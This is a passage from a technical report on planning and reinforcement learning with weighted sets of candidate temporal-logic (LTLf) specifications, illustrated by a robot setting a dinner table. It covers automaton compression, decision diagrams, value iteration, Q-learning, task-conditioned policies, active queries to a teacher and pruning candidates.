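A formula about the past can be evaluated at every step without knowing what comes next. For example, φ S ψ is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and φ S ψ was true one step ago. The planner therefore needs only one Boolean variable for each subformula whose main operator is Y or S, which stores the truth value needed from the previous step. These variables all start as false. At each step, the planner evaluates the formula from the smallest subformulas upward and then updates the variables.

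The requirement (¬bowl U plate) ∧ F bowl becomes

O(plate ∧ ¬Y O bowl) ∧ O bowl

The first half means that at some step the plate was in place and the bowl had not been in place at any earlier step. This formula needs two variables, one recording whether the bowl was in place at any earlier step and the other recording whether the first half was true one step ago. If the robot places the plate and then the bowl, the first half becomes true when the plate is placed and stays true. If the robot places the bowl first, the bowl variable is already true when the plate arrives, so the first half stays false.

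Both halves use the same bowl variable, and other candidates can use it too. In the example with 25 candidates, the planner needs 18 variables, eight for the pieces and ten for the ordering clauses. An ordering clause needs only one variable of its own because the variables for the pieces already show whether an unfulfilled clause is undecided or violated. If each candidate instead had its own automaton with 193 states, like the most likely candidate in the experiment, the tuple would need 8 bits per candidate, or 200 bits. A 26th candidate made from the same clauses would add 8 bits to the tuple but no variables to the shared version. At the end of the run, the planner evaluates all the candidates and adds up the weights of those that are true.

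De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the number of added variables is linear in the size of the formula. Since k variables have at most 2ᵏ combinations, the automaton is at most singly exponential, compared with doubly exponential for formulas about the future. However, the best known algorithms for translating a formula on finite traces into a pure-past one take triply exponential time in the worst case. Some formulas also have no short pure-past equivalent. The bell example in the previous section needs 2^(2ⁿ) automaton states, so any pure-past version must contain at least 2ⁿ subformulas with their own variables.

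Such cases should be rare for inferred candidates. De Giacomo and colleagues list past-time versions of 21 common patterns, and the translation leaves "and", "or" and "not" unchanged, so a program can translate the candidates clause by clause. Their paper covers single goals in planning problems without probabilities. The method should carry over to weighted sets in an MDP, because the variables update deterministically and in the same way for every action.

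### Forgetting how a candidate was decided

Suppose the robot receives a candidate's weight at the moment it satisfies the candidate, and nothing if it violates the candidate. After either outcome, the candidate yields no further reward, so the planner can merge "true" and "false" into one state, "decided".

For example, n formulas of the form ¬bᵢ U aᵢ, each with its own two propositions, have a product with 3ⁿ states, because each formula can be undecided, true or false. After the merge, each is either undecided or decided, so the product has 2ⁿ states, which is still exponential in n. For n = 10, the number of states falls from 59,049 to 1,024. For n = 25, it falls from about 847 billion to about 34 million.

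The reward must now depend on the transition instead of the state it leads to, because that state no longer shows whether the candidate was satisfied. The minimality theorem of Brafman and colleagues doesn't rule out this merge, because it assumes that every state shows which candidates are satisfied. The merge works for any weights, whereas the previous section's merge of final states requires their totals to match.

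The savings depend on the candidates. A formula such as F bowl can become true but never false, so there is nothing to merge. G ¬fork ∧ F bowl is still undecided once the bowl is in place, because a fork placed later would violate it. At the dinner table, if every candidate requires all eight pieces, none can become true before the robot places the last one. Until then, all decided candidates are false, so the merge affects only the final states.

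### The link to weighted automata

The merge is related to the minimization of weighted automata, which assign a number to each trace. Here the number is the total weight of the candidates that the trace satisfies. *On the Complexity of Equivalence and Minimisation for Q-weighted Automata* (2013) defines an automaton as minimal if no equivalent automaton has fewer states. The number of states in a minimal automaton equals the rank of its *Hankel matrix*, an infinite table with a row for every possible history and a column for every possible continuation. Each entry is the number assigned to that history followed by that continuation. The rank is the largest number of rows such that none is a weighted sum of the others.

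The planner can treat two histories with identical rows as the same state. When the robot receives weights along the way, the planner can also merge two histories whose rows differ by the same constant in every column, because that constant is reward the robot has already received. For example, with a single candidate of weight w, the row contains w everywhere after the candidate is satisfied and 0 everywhere after it is violated. These rows differ by w in every column, so the planner can merge the two histories.

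For the ten ordering formulas, the rank is 11, far below 1,024. Every row is a weighted sum of ten basic rows, one for each formula while it is undecided, plus a constant row for the weight already earned. *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata* (2020) describes how to build the minimal automaton, whose memory after each history is a list of entries from that history's row. In this example, 11 entries are enough: the score if the trace ends now and, for each i, the score if it ends after one more step in which only aᵢ is true. If the score after that step is higher than the current score, formula i is still undecided.

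A small weighted automaton can score a trace efficiently, but choosing actions requires a deterministic automaton. The best action depends on which formulas are undecided, and the list of 11 numbers takes a different value for each of the 1,024 possibilities, so the planner cannot plan over just 11 states.

Discounting limits the merge. Suppose all the weights are awarded at the end of the run, the discount factor is 0.95, and T steps remain. A history that satisfied a candidate of weight w is then worth w × 0.95^T more than one that violated it. This difference is no longer constant because it depends on how long the run continues, so the planner has to track the two histories separately.

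Giving the robot each candidate's weight as soon as that candidate is satisfied makes the merge exact again, but it changes the objective. Suppose two candidates have weights 0.6 and 0.4, and the discount factor is 0.95 per step. One plan satisfies both candidates at step 10, while another satisfies the first at step 1 and the second at step 20. If the robot receives all the weight at the end, the plans are worth 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 and 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so the planner chooses the first plan. If it receives each weight immediately, the first plan is still worth 0.60, but the second is worth 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.36 ≈ 0.71, so the planner chooses the second. Both plans have an expected satisfaction of 1, so without discounting they tie under either reward.

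### Storing transitions in decision diagrams

The transitions of an automaton can take up more space than its states. A transition table needs one entry per state for each combination of truth values, which is 2⁸ = 256 entries per state with eight propositions and more than 33 million with 25, even though most propositions usually make no difference in a given state.

A *binary decision diagram* replaces the table with a series of yes-or-no tests. Each test checks one proposition and leads to another test or to a final answer, called a leaf. The tests always come in the same order, and the program leaves out any test whose two branches lead to the same place. It stores identical parts of the diagram only once and points to that copy wherever it is needed. The leaves of an ordinary diagram are "true" and "false", but a *multi-terminal* diagram can have any values as leaves, such as the next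 state of an automaton.

The automaton for (¬bowl U plate) ∧ F bowl has four states, and a table of its transitions has 16 entries. As a diagram, it needs only three tests:

- Test 1: is the plate in place? If yes, go to test 2. If no, go to test 3.
- Test 2: is the bowl in place? If yes, the next state is "true". If no, it is F bowl.
- Test 3: is the bowl in place? If yes, the next state is "false". If no, it is the original formula.

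The initial state starts at test 1. The state F bowl starts at test 2, since the plate no longer matters once the order is fulfilled. Both states therefore use the same stored copy of test 2. The states "true" and "false" never change, so they need no tests. Adding 20 propositions to the environment would make the table about a million times larger but leave the diagram unchanged.

### A faster translation for obligations

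Duret-Lutz and colleagues build these diagrams directly from the formula. They use the progression rules from the first section, but apply them to all combinations of truth values at once. If tr(φ) is the diagram for φ, the rule for F becomes tr(F φ) = tr(φ) ∨ F φ, and the other temporal rules change in the same way. A proposition becomes a single test, and Boolean operators combine the leaves of their parts. For example, tr(bowl) leads to "true" if the bowl is in place and to "false" otherwise. Combining each leaf with F bowl using "or" gives "true" and F bowl, which is test 2 above. The program then merges propositionally equivalent leaves. Every new formula among the leaves becomes a state with its own diagram, and the process continues until no new formulas appear.

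The resulting automaton is *weak*, meaning that any two states that can reach each other are either both accepting or both rejecting. This property allows minimization in polynomial time. The program first has to choose whether to mark each state that the automaton can never return to as accepting or rejecting. The choice has no effect on which infinite traces the automaton accepts, but a poor one can make two equivalent states look different. A method by Christof Löding chooses markings that avoid this problem.

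The program then sorts the states into blocks and replaces each leaf with the number of the block that contains it. If two states in the same block now have different diagrams, the program puts them in separate blocks. It repeats this until no block splits, then merges the states in each block.

Duret-Lutz and colleagues added the method to Spot, a widely used library for temporal logic, and tested it on 494 formulas. Of these, 310 came from 17 families whose formulas can be made as large as desired. On 15 of the families, the new translation was faster than Spot's previous version and two other tools, often by about a factor of ten. It was also clearly faster on 108 formulas from the competition for controller-generating tools. The remaining 76 formulas, from earlier papers, were too easy to show much difference. Minimization added almost no time.

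These times include converting the diagrams back into an ordinary list of transitions, which is slow. Generating a controller does not require this conversion, and the speedup for that task was even larger.

An older method in Spot was faster on the other two families, which consist of formulas designed to have doubly exponential automata. For one of these formulas, the new method built an automaton with 7,559 states and then reduced it to the minimum of 6,207. The older method started from a nondeterministic automaton with 1,381 states, converted it to a deterministic one with 6,454, and reduced that to the same minimum. It saved time because it did not have to check formulas for equivalence during the conversion.

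All of these tests used single formulas, and nobody seems to have applied the method to a weighted set. A planner could easily translate each candidate separately. It could then combine the diagrams by pairing their leaves instead of joining them with "and", which would give the transitions of the product. But every reachable tuple would still need a starting point in the diagram. One of the 17 families is F p₁ ∧ … ∧ F pₙ, whose automaton has 2ⁿ states however compactly a program stores the transitions. The method therefore helps most when there are many propositions and few reachable tuples.

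A program can also combine these diagrams with forward generation. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (Alon, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) builds the automaton during the search for a controller, so the search can stop before the whole automaton is generated. The problem it addresses also involves uncertainty, but about variables that the controller cannot see. In one example, a variable u determines which of two requirements applies. A controller that sees u needs one step to meet the right requirement, but one that doesn't may need two, because it has to meet both. Meeting both amounts to satisfying the conjunction of two unweighted candidates.

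Diagrams can also represent randomness in the environment. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, encode an entire run of fixed length in one diagram, including the actions, the random outcomes and whether the run satisfies the specification. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the run's length, but their diagram grows at most linearly. They use it to infer a specification, not to plan for several. For a weighted set, the leaves would have to be total weights instead of "true" and "false", and with more distinct leaves, fewer parts of the diagram would be identical.

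### One state variable per candidate

A planner can avoid listing the tuples. Brafman and colleagues note that their construction naturally gives a *factored* state, with one variable for each formula in addition to the variables that describe the environment. The planner can number the |Qᵢ| states of candidate i's automaton in binary with about log₂|Qᵢ| bits. The transitions are then Boolean formulas, each of which gives the next value of one bit. Adding candidate i adds only these bits and their update formulas to the description, although it multiplies the number of tuples by |Qᵢ|.

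A compact description is useful only if the planner can solve the problem without expanding it. Cao, Schewe and colleagues (2026) avoid this expansion in *Optimal LTLf Synthesis*, for a problem close to the one in this report. They start with a set of formulas on finite traces, each with a value between 0 and 1, and an agent that cannot guarantee satisfying all of them together. The agent controls some propositions and the environment controls the rest. There are no probabilities, and the agent has to prepare for the worst the environment could do.

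Their main example is a robot with five equally valuable goals, one for each of five rooms. It first has to choose between two paths. One leads to Room 1. The other leads to a switch, where the environment sends the robot either toward Rooms 2 and 3 or toward Rooms 4 and 5. Cao and colleagues define three objectives:

- *Max-guarantee* maximizes the total value of the formulas that the agent can promise to satisfy before the run begins. The robot takes the path to Room 1, since it can't promise any particular room on the other path.
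- *Max-observation* maximizes the total value that the agent achieves in the worst case, even if the satisfied formulas vary from run to run. The robot takes the path with the switch because it will visit two rooms either way.
- *Incremental max-observation* also makes the best of favorable situations during the run. Suppose the robot has visited Room 2 and can go either to Room 3 or to Rooms 4 and 5. Continuing to Room 3 is enough to achieve the original total of two, but the incremental strategy goes to Rooms 4 and 5 and achieves three.

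To find a max-observation strategy, the program tries the possible total values from highest to lowest. For each value v, the target is the set of product states in which the satisfied formulas are worth at least v. The program works backward from the target, repeatedly adding every state from which the agent has a choice that leads into the set whatever the environment does. If the resulting set contains the initial state, the agent can guarantee v, and the search stops.

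The weights of n formulas can add up to 2ⁿ different totals, and each total requires its own pass over the product. A binary search over the totals cuts this to about n passes. For the incremental objective, an improved algorithm adds the states it has already solved for higher values to the next target. It then considers each product state at most twice, so it runs in time linear in the size of the product. All the problems remain 2EXPTIME-complete, as with a single formula.

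The program stores each set of product states as a binary decision diagram over the bits of the separate automata, instead of listing the states one by one. Cao and colleagues tested it on 1,145 specifications from the synthesis competition, each a conjunction of 2 to 50 formulas that no strategy can guarantee in full. They ran it on a laptop with a limit of 300 seconds per specification.

| Method | Specifications solved |
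|---|---|
| Max-guarantee | 1,060 |
| Basic max-observation | 1,005 |
| Incremental, extending the basic algorithm | 1,006 |
| Incremental, improved algorithm | 1,008 |

In 30 cases, the program ran out of time while building the automata of the individual formulas. Max-guarantee solved the most specifications, probably because it tests one subset of formulas at a time and can leave out the automata of the others. Max-observation achieved a higher value in only 16 cases. The improved algorithm was not always faster in practice, because its larger targets made each step take longer.

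The target sets caused some of the failures. In one case, the agent had to satisfy at least 16 of 20 formulas, and there are 4,845 different sets of exactly 16. The target was a large "or" over such combinations, and the diagrams became too big. If the formulas have equal value, a better construction might help, since a diagram that checks them one after another only has to count how many are satisfied. If each formula had one bit showing whether it is satisfied, 20 formulas would need at most 210 tests. The sets that the program computes while working backward could still be large. With unequal values, the number of partial sums can double with each formula.

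### Worst-case value and expected satisfaction

If the formulas are the candidates of a weighted set and their values are the weights, max-observation maximizes the smallest total weight satisfied across a policy's possible runs. Expected satisfaction is the average total weight over all runs. Both objectives add up the candidates by weight, so the worst case is taken only over the environment's behavior. A policy's worst-case total is never higher than its expected satisfaction, so the max-observation value is a lower bound on the best expected satisfaction achievable in the MDP.

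The bound can be far too low. In an earlier example, placing the bowl alone always satisfies a candidate of weight 0.7, while placing the plate first satisfies both candidates with probability r and otherwise satisfies neither. The worst-case total is 0.7 for the bowl alone and 0 for the plate first. A max-observation strategy therefore places the bowl alone even if r is 0.99, when placing the plate first has an expected satisfaction of 0.99.

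Planning for the worst case gives no guidance for the simulated dinner table. Any attempt to place an object can fail, so an adversary could make every attempt fail, and no strategy could guarantee a candidate that requires a piece on the table. Max-observation is more suitable when the outcomes depend on an opponent or when their probabilities are unknown.

The factored state would work just as well for expected satisfaction, but the planner would have to store more about each state. Cao and colleagues only need to know whether a state belongs to a set, so their diagrams have two leaves, but a planner that maximizes an expectation needs a number for every state. Researchers have long used multi-terminal diagrams for this in MDPs, and the diagrams stay small if many states have the same value. With ten independent ordering formulas of different weights, however, the 1,024 sets of undecided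 formulas could all have different values, and the diagram would need at least 1,024 leaves.

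## Solving the compiled problem and reusing it when the weights change

The compiled problem is an ordinary MDP, so any standard algorithm can solve it. The choice depends mainly on whether the transition probabilities are known and whether visiting every state is practical.

### Planning with a known model

Value iteration computes V(x, q), the highest expected reward that the robot can still earn from environment state x and automaton state q. It starts with zeros and repeatedly applies

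V(x, q) ← the maximum over actions a of Σ T(x′ | x, a) · [R(q′) + γV(x′, q′)]

where the sum runs over the possible next states x′, and q′ is the tuple that results from progressing every candidate in q through the labels f(x′). Final states keep the value 0, because the robot has already received its reward on entering them.

The dinner table has at most 3,280 reachable states, as shown earlier. With up to eight actions per state and two outcomes per action, one pass over the states sums at most 52,480 terms. If a failed attempt leaves the table unchanged and there is no discounting, the planner needs only one pass, working backward from the full table. Failures then don't lower a state's value, so each state is worth as much as the best state reachable with one more placement.

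A linear program needs the same information and would have one variable for each state-action pair, or at most 26,240 here. It is useful when the problem has extra constraints, such as a minimum probability for each candidate, because a single run of value iteration can't handle them.

Forward search creates product states only as it needs them. Before each action, the planner simulates possible continuations from the current state. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026) does this for a single formula with Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more simulations on the actions that look promising. When a simulation reaches a new state, the planner estimates that state's value by following a simpler policy to the end or, if the states are continuous, by using a neural network. It stops a simulation early when the automaton reaches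 a state from which it can never accept, since the value there is zero.

A weaker version of the same shortcut would work for a weighted set. The expected satisfaction from any state cannot exceed the total weight of the candidates that are not yet violated. If the planner already has a plan worth 0.8, it can ignore every branch in which candidates with a total weight above 0.2 have been violated. Hau and Abate write that creating states on demand avoids any scalability problem from the automaton. This is true of storage, but a good decision may still require very many simulations if the candidates are independent and the run is long.

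### Learning without a model

Q-learning doesn't need the transition probabilities. It keeps an estimate Q(x, q, a) of the value of taking action a in state (x, q) and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each real step to (x′, q′) with reward r, it moves the estimate part of the way toward what the step suggests:

Q(x, q, a) ← (1 − α) Q(x, q, a) + α [r + γ · the maximum over a′ of Q(x′, q′, a′)]

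The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. (In earlier sections, α stood for a trace.)

Shah, Li and Shah used Q-learning for all their experiments. Value iteration would also have worked because they had written the simulator themselves, but a robot that has to learn how its own gripper behaves can't use it. Learning also has weaker guarantees. Cambridge Yang and colleagues proved in 2021 that a learner is guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy within a bounded number of steps only if the formula can be checked within a fixed number of steps (recounted in Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues, *Provably Correct Automata Embeddings for Optimal Automata-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). F bowl fails this condition because the bowl may arrive arbitrarily late. A time limit on the run, or discounting, restores the guarantee but slightly changes the objective.

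### One step, many updates

Plain Q-learning is wasteful here because it updates estimates only for the current automaton state, even though what the robot learns about the environment from each move applies in every automaton state. The *counterfactual update*, which Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues developed for reward machines, uses each step to update the estimates for all of them.

In the small world with corners W0, W1 and W2, the candidates are to visit each corner, with weights 0.4, 0.25 and 0.35. Suppose the robot has visited only W1 and now moves from there to W2. This earns nothing because the robot still hasn't visited W0, and if all estimates are zero, the ordinary update leaves them at zero. But the program can also use the automaton to calculate what the same move would have led to if the robot had already visited W0. All three candidates would have come true, with a reward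 of 1. With α = 0.5, the estimate for moving to W2 in that situation rises from 0 to 0.5, although the robot has never been in it.

Shah, Li and Shah list the properties that make this valid. The reward depends only on the automaton state, the available actions depend only on the environment state, and all the randomness is in the environment. The learning method must also be off-policy, as Q-learning is, meaning that it can learn about behavior other than the robot's own.

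To measure the effect of counterfactual updates, the researchers trained two learners on the dinner-table belief with its 25 candidates, one with the updates and one without. Both took a random action 30% of the time during training. After every training episode, the researchers ran 50 test episodes with a softmax policy and recorded the final rewards. They repeated this procedure 10 times for each learner. The learner with counterfactual updates improved faster and varied less between repetitions. The researchers plotted the median and quartiles as curves but didn't quantify the speedup.

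Updating this way reduces the number of steps taken in the environment but requires more computation per step, since each move triggers as many as 3,025 updates. In the dinner-table environment, most of these updates are useless because each arrangement of the pieces is compatible with only about 13 automaton states on average (3,280 divided by 256). The useless updates involve combinations that can never occur, such as an empty table on which the plate has already been placed. They are harmless, but skipping them would not slow learning. When the environment's state records only the robot's position, far more combinations can occur, so the extra updates are more useful.

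Every algorithm produces a policy with an action for every state, which is more robust than a fixed sequence of actions. When an object was hidden from the real robot's camera, the robot placed the other objects first and then waited for the missing one to reappear.

### Changing the weights

The transition rule of the compiled problem depends on the environment's probabilities and the progression of each candidate formula. The weights appear only in the reward for final states, so new evidence about the task changes the weights and those rewards but not the automaton.

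The table shows this for the two candidates from the earlier example. New demonstrations raise the weight of the stricter one (plate before bowl) from 0.3 to 0.6.

| Final state | Reward at 0.3 and 0.7 | Reward at 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished in order | 1 | 1 |
| Bowl too early | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Fork placed | −1 | −1 |

Only one entry changes, but this can change the best policy. Suppose again that placing the bowl alone always works, while placing the plate first works with probability 0.5 and otherwise ruins the run. Under the old weights, placing the bowl alone has an expected satisfaction of 0.7 and is the better choice. Under the new weights, its expected satisfaction drops to 0.4, and the robot should start with the plate.

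When the weights change, the planner has to solve the problem again, but it can reuse much of its earlier work. For any fixed policy π, the probabilities P₁(π), …, Pₙ(π) do not depend on the weights. If the planner has stored them, it can compute the policy's new expected satisfaction with one weighted sum, and it can compare a library of old policies the same way. A learner can also keep its recorded steps, each of which records that action a led from x to x′. It can replay them through the automaton with the new rewards, without moving the robot.

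Small changes may not justify any new planning. If a policy was optimal for the old weights wᵢ, then under the new weights wᵢ′ it falls short of the best expected satisfaction by at most

|w₁′ − w₁| + … + |wₙ′ − wₙ|

This holds because changing the weights shifts the difference between two policies' values by the sum of (wᵢ′ − wᵢ) times the difference in their Pᵢ, and no two probabilities differ by more than 1. If the weights move from 0.3 and 0.7 to 0.35 and 0.65, the old policy loses at most 0.1. *Motion Planning Under Temporal Logic Specifications In Semantically Unknown Environments* (2025) similarly notes that recomputing a policy after every step takes a lot of computation and is often unnecessary. In that work, the robot has a single known formula and revises its beliefs about which labels apply where.

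The automaton itself has to be changed or rebuilt in three cases. First, the inference program samples formulas, so it can easily find a candidate it missed before. The planner then builds the new formula's automaton, attaches it to the product and repeats the search for reachable tuples. Second, if the planner merged final states because their total weights matched, it has to separate them again when the new totals differ. Third, under the "most likely" and "chance constrained" criteria, the weights also determine which candidates go into the product, so a new ranking can require a new product.

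### Policies that take the task as input

A more radical way to reuse work is to train one policy for many tasks. A neural network takes the formula or its automaton as input, along with the robot's observations, and is trained on a wide variety of randomly generated tasks. At run time, it can act on a new task without further training. For a weighted set, this could avoid both building the product and solving the MDP each time the belief changes.

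The closest match is the method in *Compositional Automata Embeddings for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Yalcinkaya, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2024). A task is a list of automata, all of which must accept. The method represents each automaton as a graph and connects their current states to a common "and" node. A graph neural network then encodes the combined graph as 32 numbers, which the policy takes as input. The method never builds the product of the automata, which could have 10²⁵ states for twenty-five automata with ten states each. The combined graph would represent those automata with 250 states plus their transitions.

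The network that reads the automata was first trained in a dummy environment where the agent can make any proposition true, so it had to learn only the logic. Training used at most five automata at a time, but the network handled lists of up to ten simple ones with almost 100% success. In a 7 × 7 grid world with letters to visit or avoid, the resulting policies satisfied over 95% of the random tasks they were trained on.

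The price is the guarantee of an optimal policy. Yalcinkaya, Lauffer and colleagues give the strongest theoretical result, in two parts:

- Learning a policy for a whole class of automata takes a number of nearly wasted steps that is polynomial in the number of environment states times the number of automata in the class. This sounds better than it is. With 12 input symbols, eight ordinary states and two final ones, there are 10⁹⁶ possible transition tables, before removing duplicates.
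- Their training method gives different tasks different lists of numbers, so the policy can always tell them apart. The proof assumes that training reaches its optimum, which, as they note, usually happens but is not certain. They found no two tasks with the same numbers in their samples, even among automata with up to 20 states after training on at most ten.

Neither part shows how well a trained network will do on a particular new task, so the evidence has to come from experiments. Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026), in *Jaxolotl*, reimplemented six methods of this kind and compared them in four environments, with 10 training runs per method and 512 test episodes per formula. The best method without hand-made preprocessing came from *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2026) and satisfied 90% to 96% of the finite tasks. LTL2Action (2021) satisfied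 4% to 43%.

*One Subgoal at a Time* (2025) did even better, with 99% or more in three environments, but it needs a hand-designed function that reduces the observation to what matters for the next subgoal. It also looks only one subgoal ahead. In one test, the agent had to choose between two one-way conveyor belts at the start. The earlier goals lay along both belts, but only one belt led to the last goal. Methods that pursue one subgoal at a time chose correctly half the time, while those that read the whole task generally kept high success rates even with 32 goals in a row. Such choices are common when planning for a weighted set, because an action that helps one candidate may rule out several others.

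Policies that read the whole task can also do worse as tasks grow. In a simulated robot-arm environment, every method without the hand-designed function got worse as the number of propositions increased, and the strongest of them declined sharply beyond nine. The dinner table has eight propositions. Zhang, Zhou and Kan (2026), in *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, tested policies on tasks with more parts joined by "and" than they had seen in training. On avoidance tasks with a simulated moving robot, average return fell from 0.81 to 0.61 for the 2024 method, from 0.90 to 0.54 for *DeepLTL*, and from 1.00 to 0.74 for their own method. The nearly perfect score with ten automata in the dummy environment is therefore a poor guide to performance when the agent also has to move. Twenty-five candidates would also be much further beyond the training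 range than ten.

None of these papers tests a weighted set. The 2024 method gives a reward of +1 only if all the automata accept, so it plans for the conjunction and gives no reward for partial success. A planner could apply the method to subsets of the candidates. If a policy satisfies all the candidates in a subset with probability P, its expected satisfaction is at least P times the subset's total weight, and the planner could pick the subset with the largest product. But n candidates have 2ⁿ subsets, and this approach would never find a policy that hedges between incompatible formulas. In the earlier example with three actions, it would choose a₁ or a₂, but never a₃, which satisfies each of two incompatible formulas with probability 0.5.

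A more natural approach would be to write each candidate's weight on its graph and train with the weighted sum as the reward. The network would then also handle new weights without retraining. It is not known whether this works, but one could easily check the trained policy by running it many times in simulation, progressing each candidate along the trace and averaging the satisfied weight. This doesn't require building a product, and with 20,000 runs the standard error is at most 0.0035. This measures how good the policy is, but not how much better another policy could be.

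### Asking about the most doubtful run

The compiled problem can also help the robot improve its weights. As an earlier section showed, the probability that a teacher accepts a finished run is (1 + R)/2, where R is the run's reward on the ±1 scale. This equals S, the total weight of the candidates that the run satisfies, since R = S − (1 − S). A reward of 0 therefore means that the teacher is equally likely to accept or reject the run. These probabilities assume that the true formula is in the set, the weights are right and the teacher makes no mistakes.

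Shah, Wadhwania and Shah reuse the compiled MDP to choose what to ask a teacher. Their robot selects the automaton's final state with the reward closest to 0. It then solves the same MDP with a different reward: +1 for the selected state, 0 for every state on a path to it, and −1 for all other states. The robot follows the resulting policy to perform the chosen run, and the teacher says whether it was acceptable.

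In the example with weights 0.3 and 0.7, the final states have acceptance probabilities of 1, 0.7 and 0. Both candidates allow placing the plate and then the bowl, and both forbid placing the fork, so the robot would learn nothing from either action. It therefore places the bowl alone to find out whether the order matters. The teacher will probably accept this only if it doesn't.

The rule has a justification in information theory. When the teacher never errs, the expected information from an answer depends only on the probability of acceptance. It is 1 bit at 0.5, 0.88 bits at 0.7 and nothing at 0 or 1. Each answer gives at most one bit on average, so with 25 equally likely candidates the robot may need five questions to find the right one, even if each question splits the set as evenly as possible. The rule takes only the automaton into account, so the most doubtful final state may be one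 that the robot can't reach, or can reach only with luck.

After each answer, the robot updates its weights. The researchers extended the likelihood from the first section, which covers accepted runs, to rejected ones. A formula with N clauses has 2ᴺ − 1 patterns in which at least one clause is broken, so a rejection barely changes the relative odds of candidates that the run violates. By this count, if a rejected run violates one candidate with three clauses and another with two, the odds of the longer candidate against the shorter are multiplied by 6/7. An accepted run that satisfies both doubles those odds. Rejections are informative mainly because they greatly reduce the weight of every candidate that the run satisfies.

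### How well the questions work

Shah, Wadhwania and Shah first tested the method in a simulated world with up to five places to visit and five to avoid. They ran 200 trials for each number of questions from one to six, each trial with a new true formula. The learner began every trial with two demonstrations. It then asked about the runs it was least sure about, asked about runs made of random actions, or received the same number of further demonstrations.

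The experiments measured how uncertain the final belief was and what share of clauses it had in common with the true formula. Doubtful runs and extra demonstrations reduced the uncertainty about equally, while random runs reduced it more slowly. Median similarity to the true formula was highest with doubtful runs, and their lead grew with the number of questions. The conditions were favorable, however, because the true formulas came from the learner's own prior and the simulated teacher never made a mistake.

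In a later study, 15 participants taught a real robot in person (three more dropped out when the hardware failed), and 12 taught it by video during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each participant gave two demonstrations and judged three doubtful runs, after which the robot performed the task three times. In the first task, the robot had to place five objects, with the dinner plate, small plate and bowl in that order. In the second, which six of the remote participants taught, it had to place the dinner plate and then the bowl. The knife and fork were optional, and the small plate was forbidden.

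The robot made no mistakes in any of the final performances. The paper gives the similarity between the final beliefs and the true formula as an average of 0.86 in the introduction and a median of 0.83 in the results. The median was 0.87 for the first task and 0.78 for the second. The true formula ended up as the most likely candidate for 14 of 21 participants in the first task and 2 of 6 in the second.

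For 11 of the 27 participants, then, the robot behaved correctly even though its best guess at the task was wrong. This is expected of a policy built to satisfy many candidates at once, since following an unnecessary rule rarely makes a run unacceptable. Flawless performances are therefore weak evidence that the robot has identified the task correctly. Because every participant used the same procedure, the study can't show how much the choice of questions contributed.

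In the later *Interactive Robot Training for Complex Tasks*, the robot also chooses whether to ask for a demonstration or for an assessment of its own run. This helped it learn the true task even when the simulated teacher did not pick especially instructive examples. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) describe a learner that has no candidate formulas and doesn't know the propositions. It asks for extensions of trajectories it has already seen until it can reconstruct the reward machine.

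### Learning during a run

The robot learns between runs. During a run the weights are constant, so a plan from the compiled problem never includes an action meant to find out which candidate is true. Even the doubtful runs come from a separate reward, which the robot uses when someone tells it that a teacher is available.

Planning with fixed weights can lead to a worse plan when the robot could find out which formula is intended. Suppose the robot whose battery lasts for one trip, with the candidates F a (weight 0.6) and F b (weight 0.4), could first pass the owner's desk, where the owner would tell it which room to visit, but this detour drains the battery with probability 0.1. With fixed weights, taking the detour and then going to room a has an expected satisfaction of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, compared with 0.6 for going there directly, so the planner rejects the detour. If the planner accounted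 for the owner's answer, the detour would be worth 0.9, because the robot would then know where to go. Updating the weights when feedback arrives and then planning again doesn't solve the problem, because the robot would never pass the desk to get the feedback.

To value information correctly, the state must include the environment state x, the tuple q and the current weights b. After each piece of feedback, the new weight of candidate i is proportional to its old weight times the probability of that feedback if φᵢ is true. This probability can often be read from the tuple. If the teacher objects as soon as the true formula is violated, an objection after an early bowl means that the true formula is among the candidates that have just become false, and silence means that it is among the others. Here the robot learns this too late for the current run, which it has already spoiled if the stricter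 candidate is true, but it can use the information in the next run.

Hau and Abate plan with a state of exactly this form, but their belief is about how the environment behaves, and the formula is known. *RM-VLM* (2026) tracks a belief about what has already happened. Its robot recognizes propositions in camera images, which is error-prone, so the policy takes as input a probability for each state of the reward machine. Either design could be combined with uncertainty about the formula, but the state would grow again.

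Even without those additions, the problem becomes very large. If each answer only rules out some of 25 candidates, there are over 33 million possible sets of survivors. Each set can give different weights, and each could in principle occur with any of the 3,280 states of the dinner table. Value iteration over all these combinations is unrealistic. Forward search is more promising because it only has to consider the answers that could follow from the present situation. Each simulation could draw one candidate according to the current weights, treat it as the true formula and generate the teacher's reactions from it, much as Hau and Abate draw one possible environment from their belief.

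## Dropping unlikely candidates

The methods described so far keep every candidate. A planner can also shrink the compiled problem by pruning, which means leaving out the candidates with the smallest weights. Unlike sharing structure, pruning can change which policy is best.

There are two common ways to choose which candidates to keep. Pruning by rank keeps a fixed number of the most likely candidates, and the "most likely" criterion keeps only one. Pruning by cumulative probability adds candidates from most to least likely until their weights total at least 1 − δ, as the "chance constrained" criterion does. The total weight of the dropped candidates is the *pruned mass*, ε.

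Pruning by rank limits the number of automata, but ε can be large. Pruning by cumulative probability ensures that ε is at most δ, but it may keep almost every candidate. With 25 equally likely candidates, keeping the top four gives ε = 0.84, while setting δ = 0.1 keeps 23.

Both methods can go wrong if the same requirement appears in the set in several forms. A requirement with a total weight of 0.2 could be split among four equivalent formulas with 0.05 each, and the planner might drop all four. The planner should therefore merge equivalent candidates before dropping any. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa et al., 2026) does this for candidates that come from ambiguous written instructions. Its program converts the formulas to a standard form and adds up the scores of those that match.

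### How much pruning can cost

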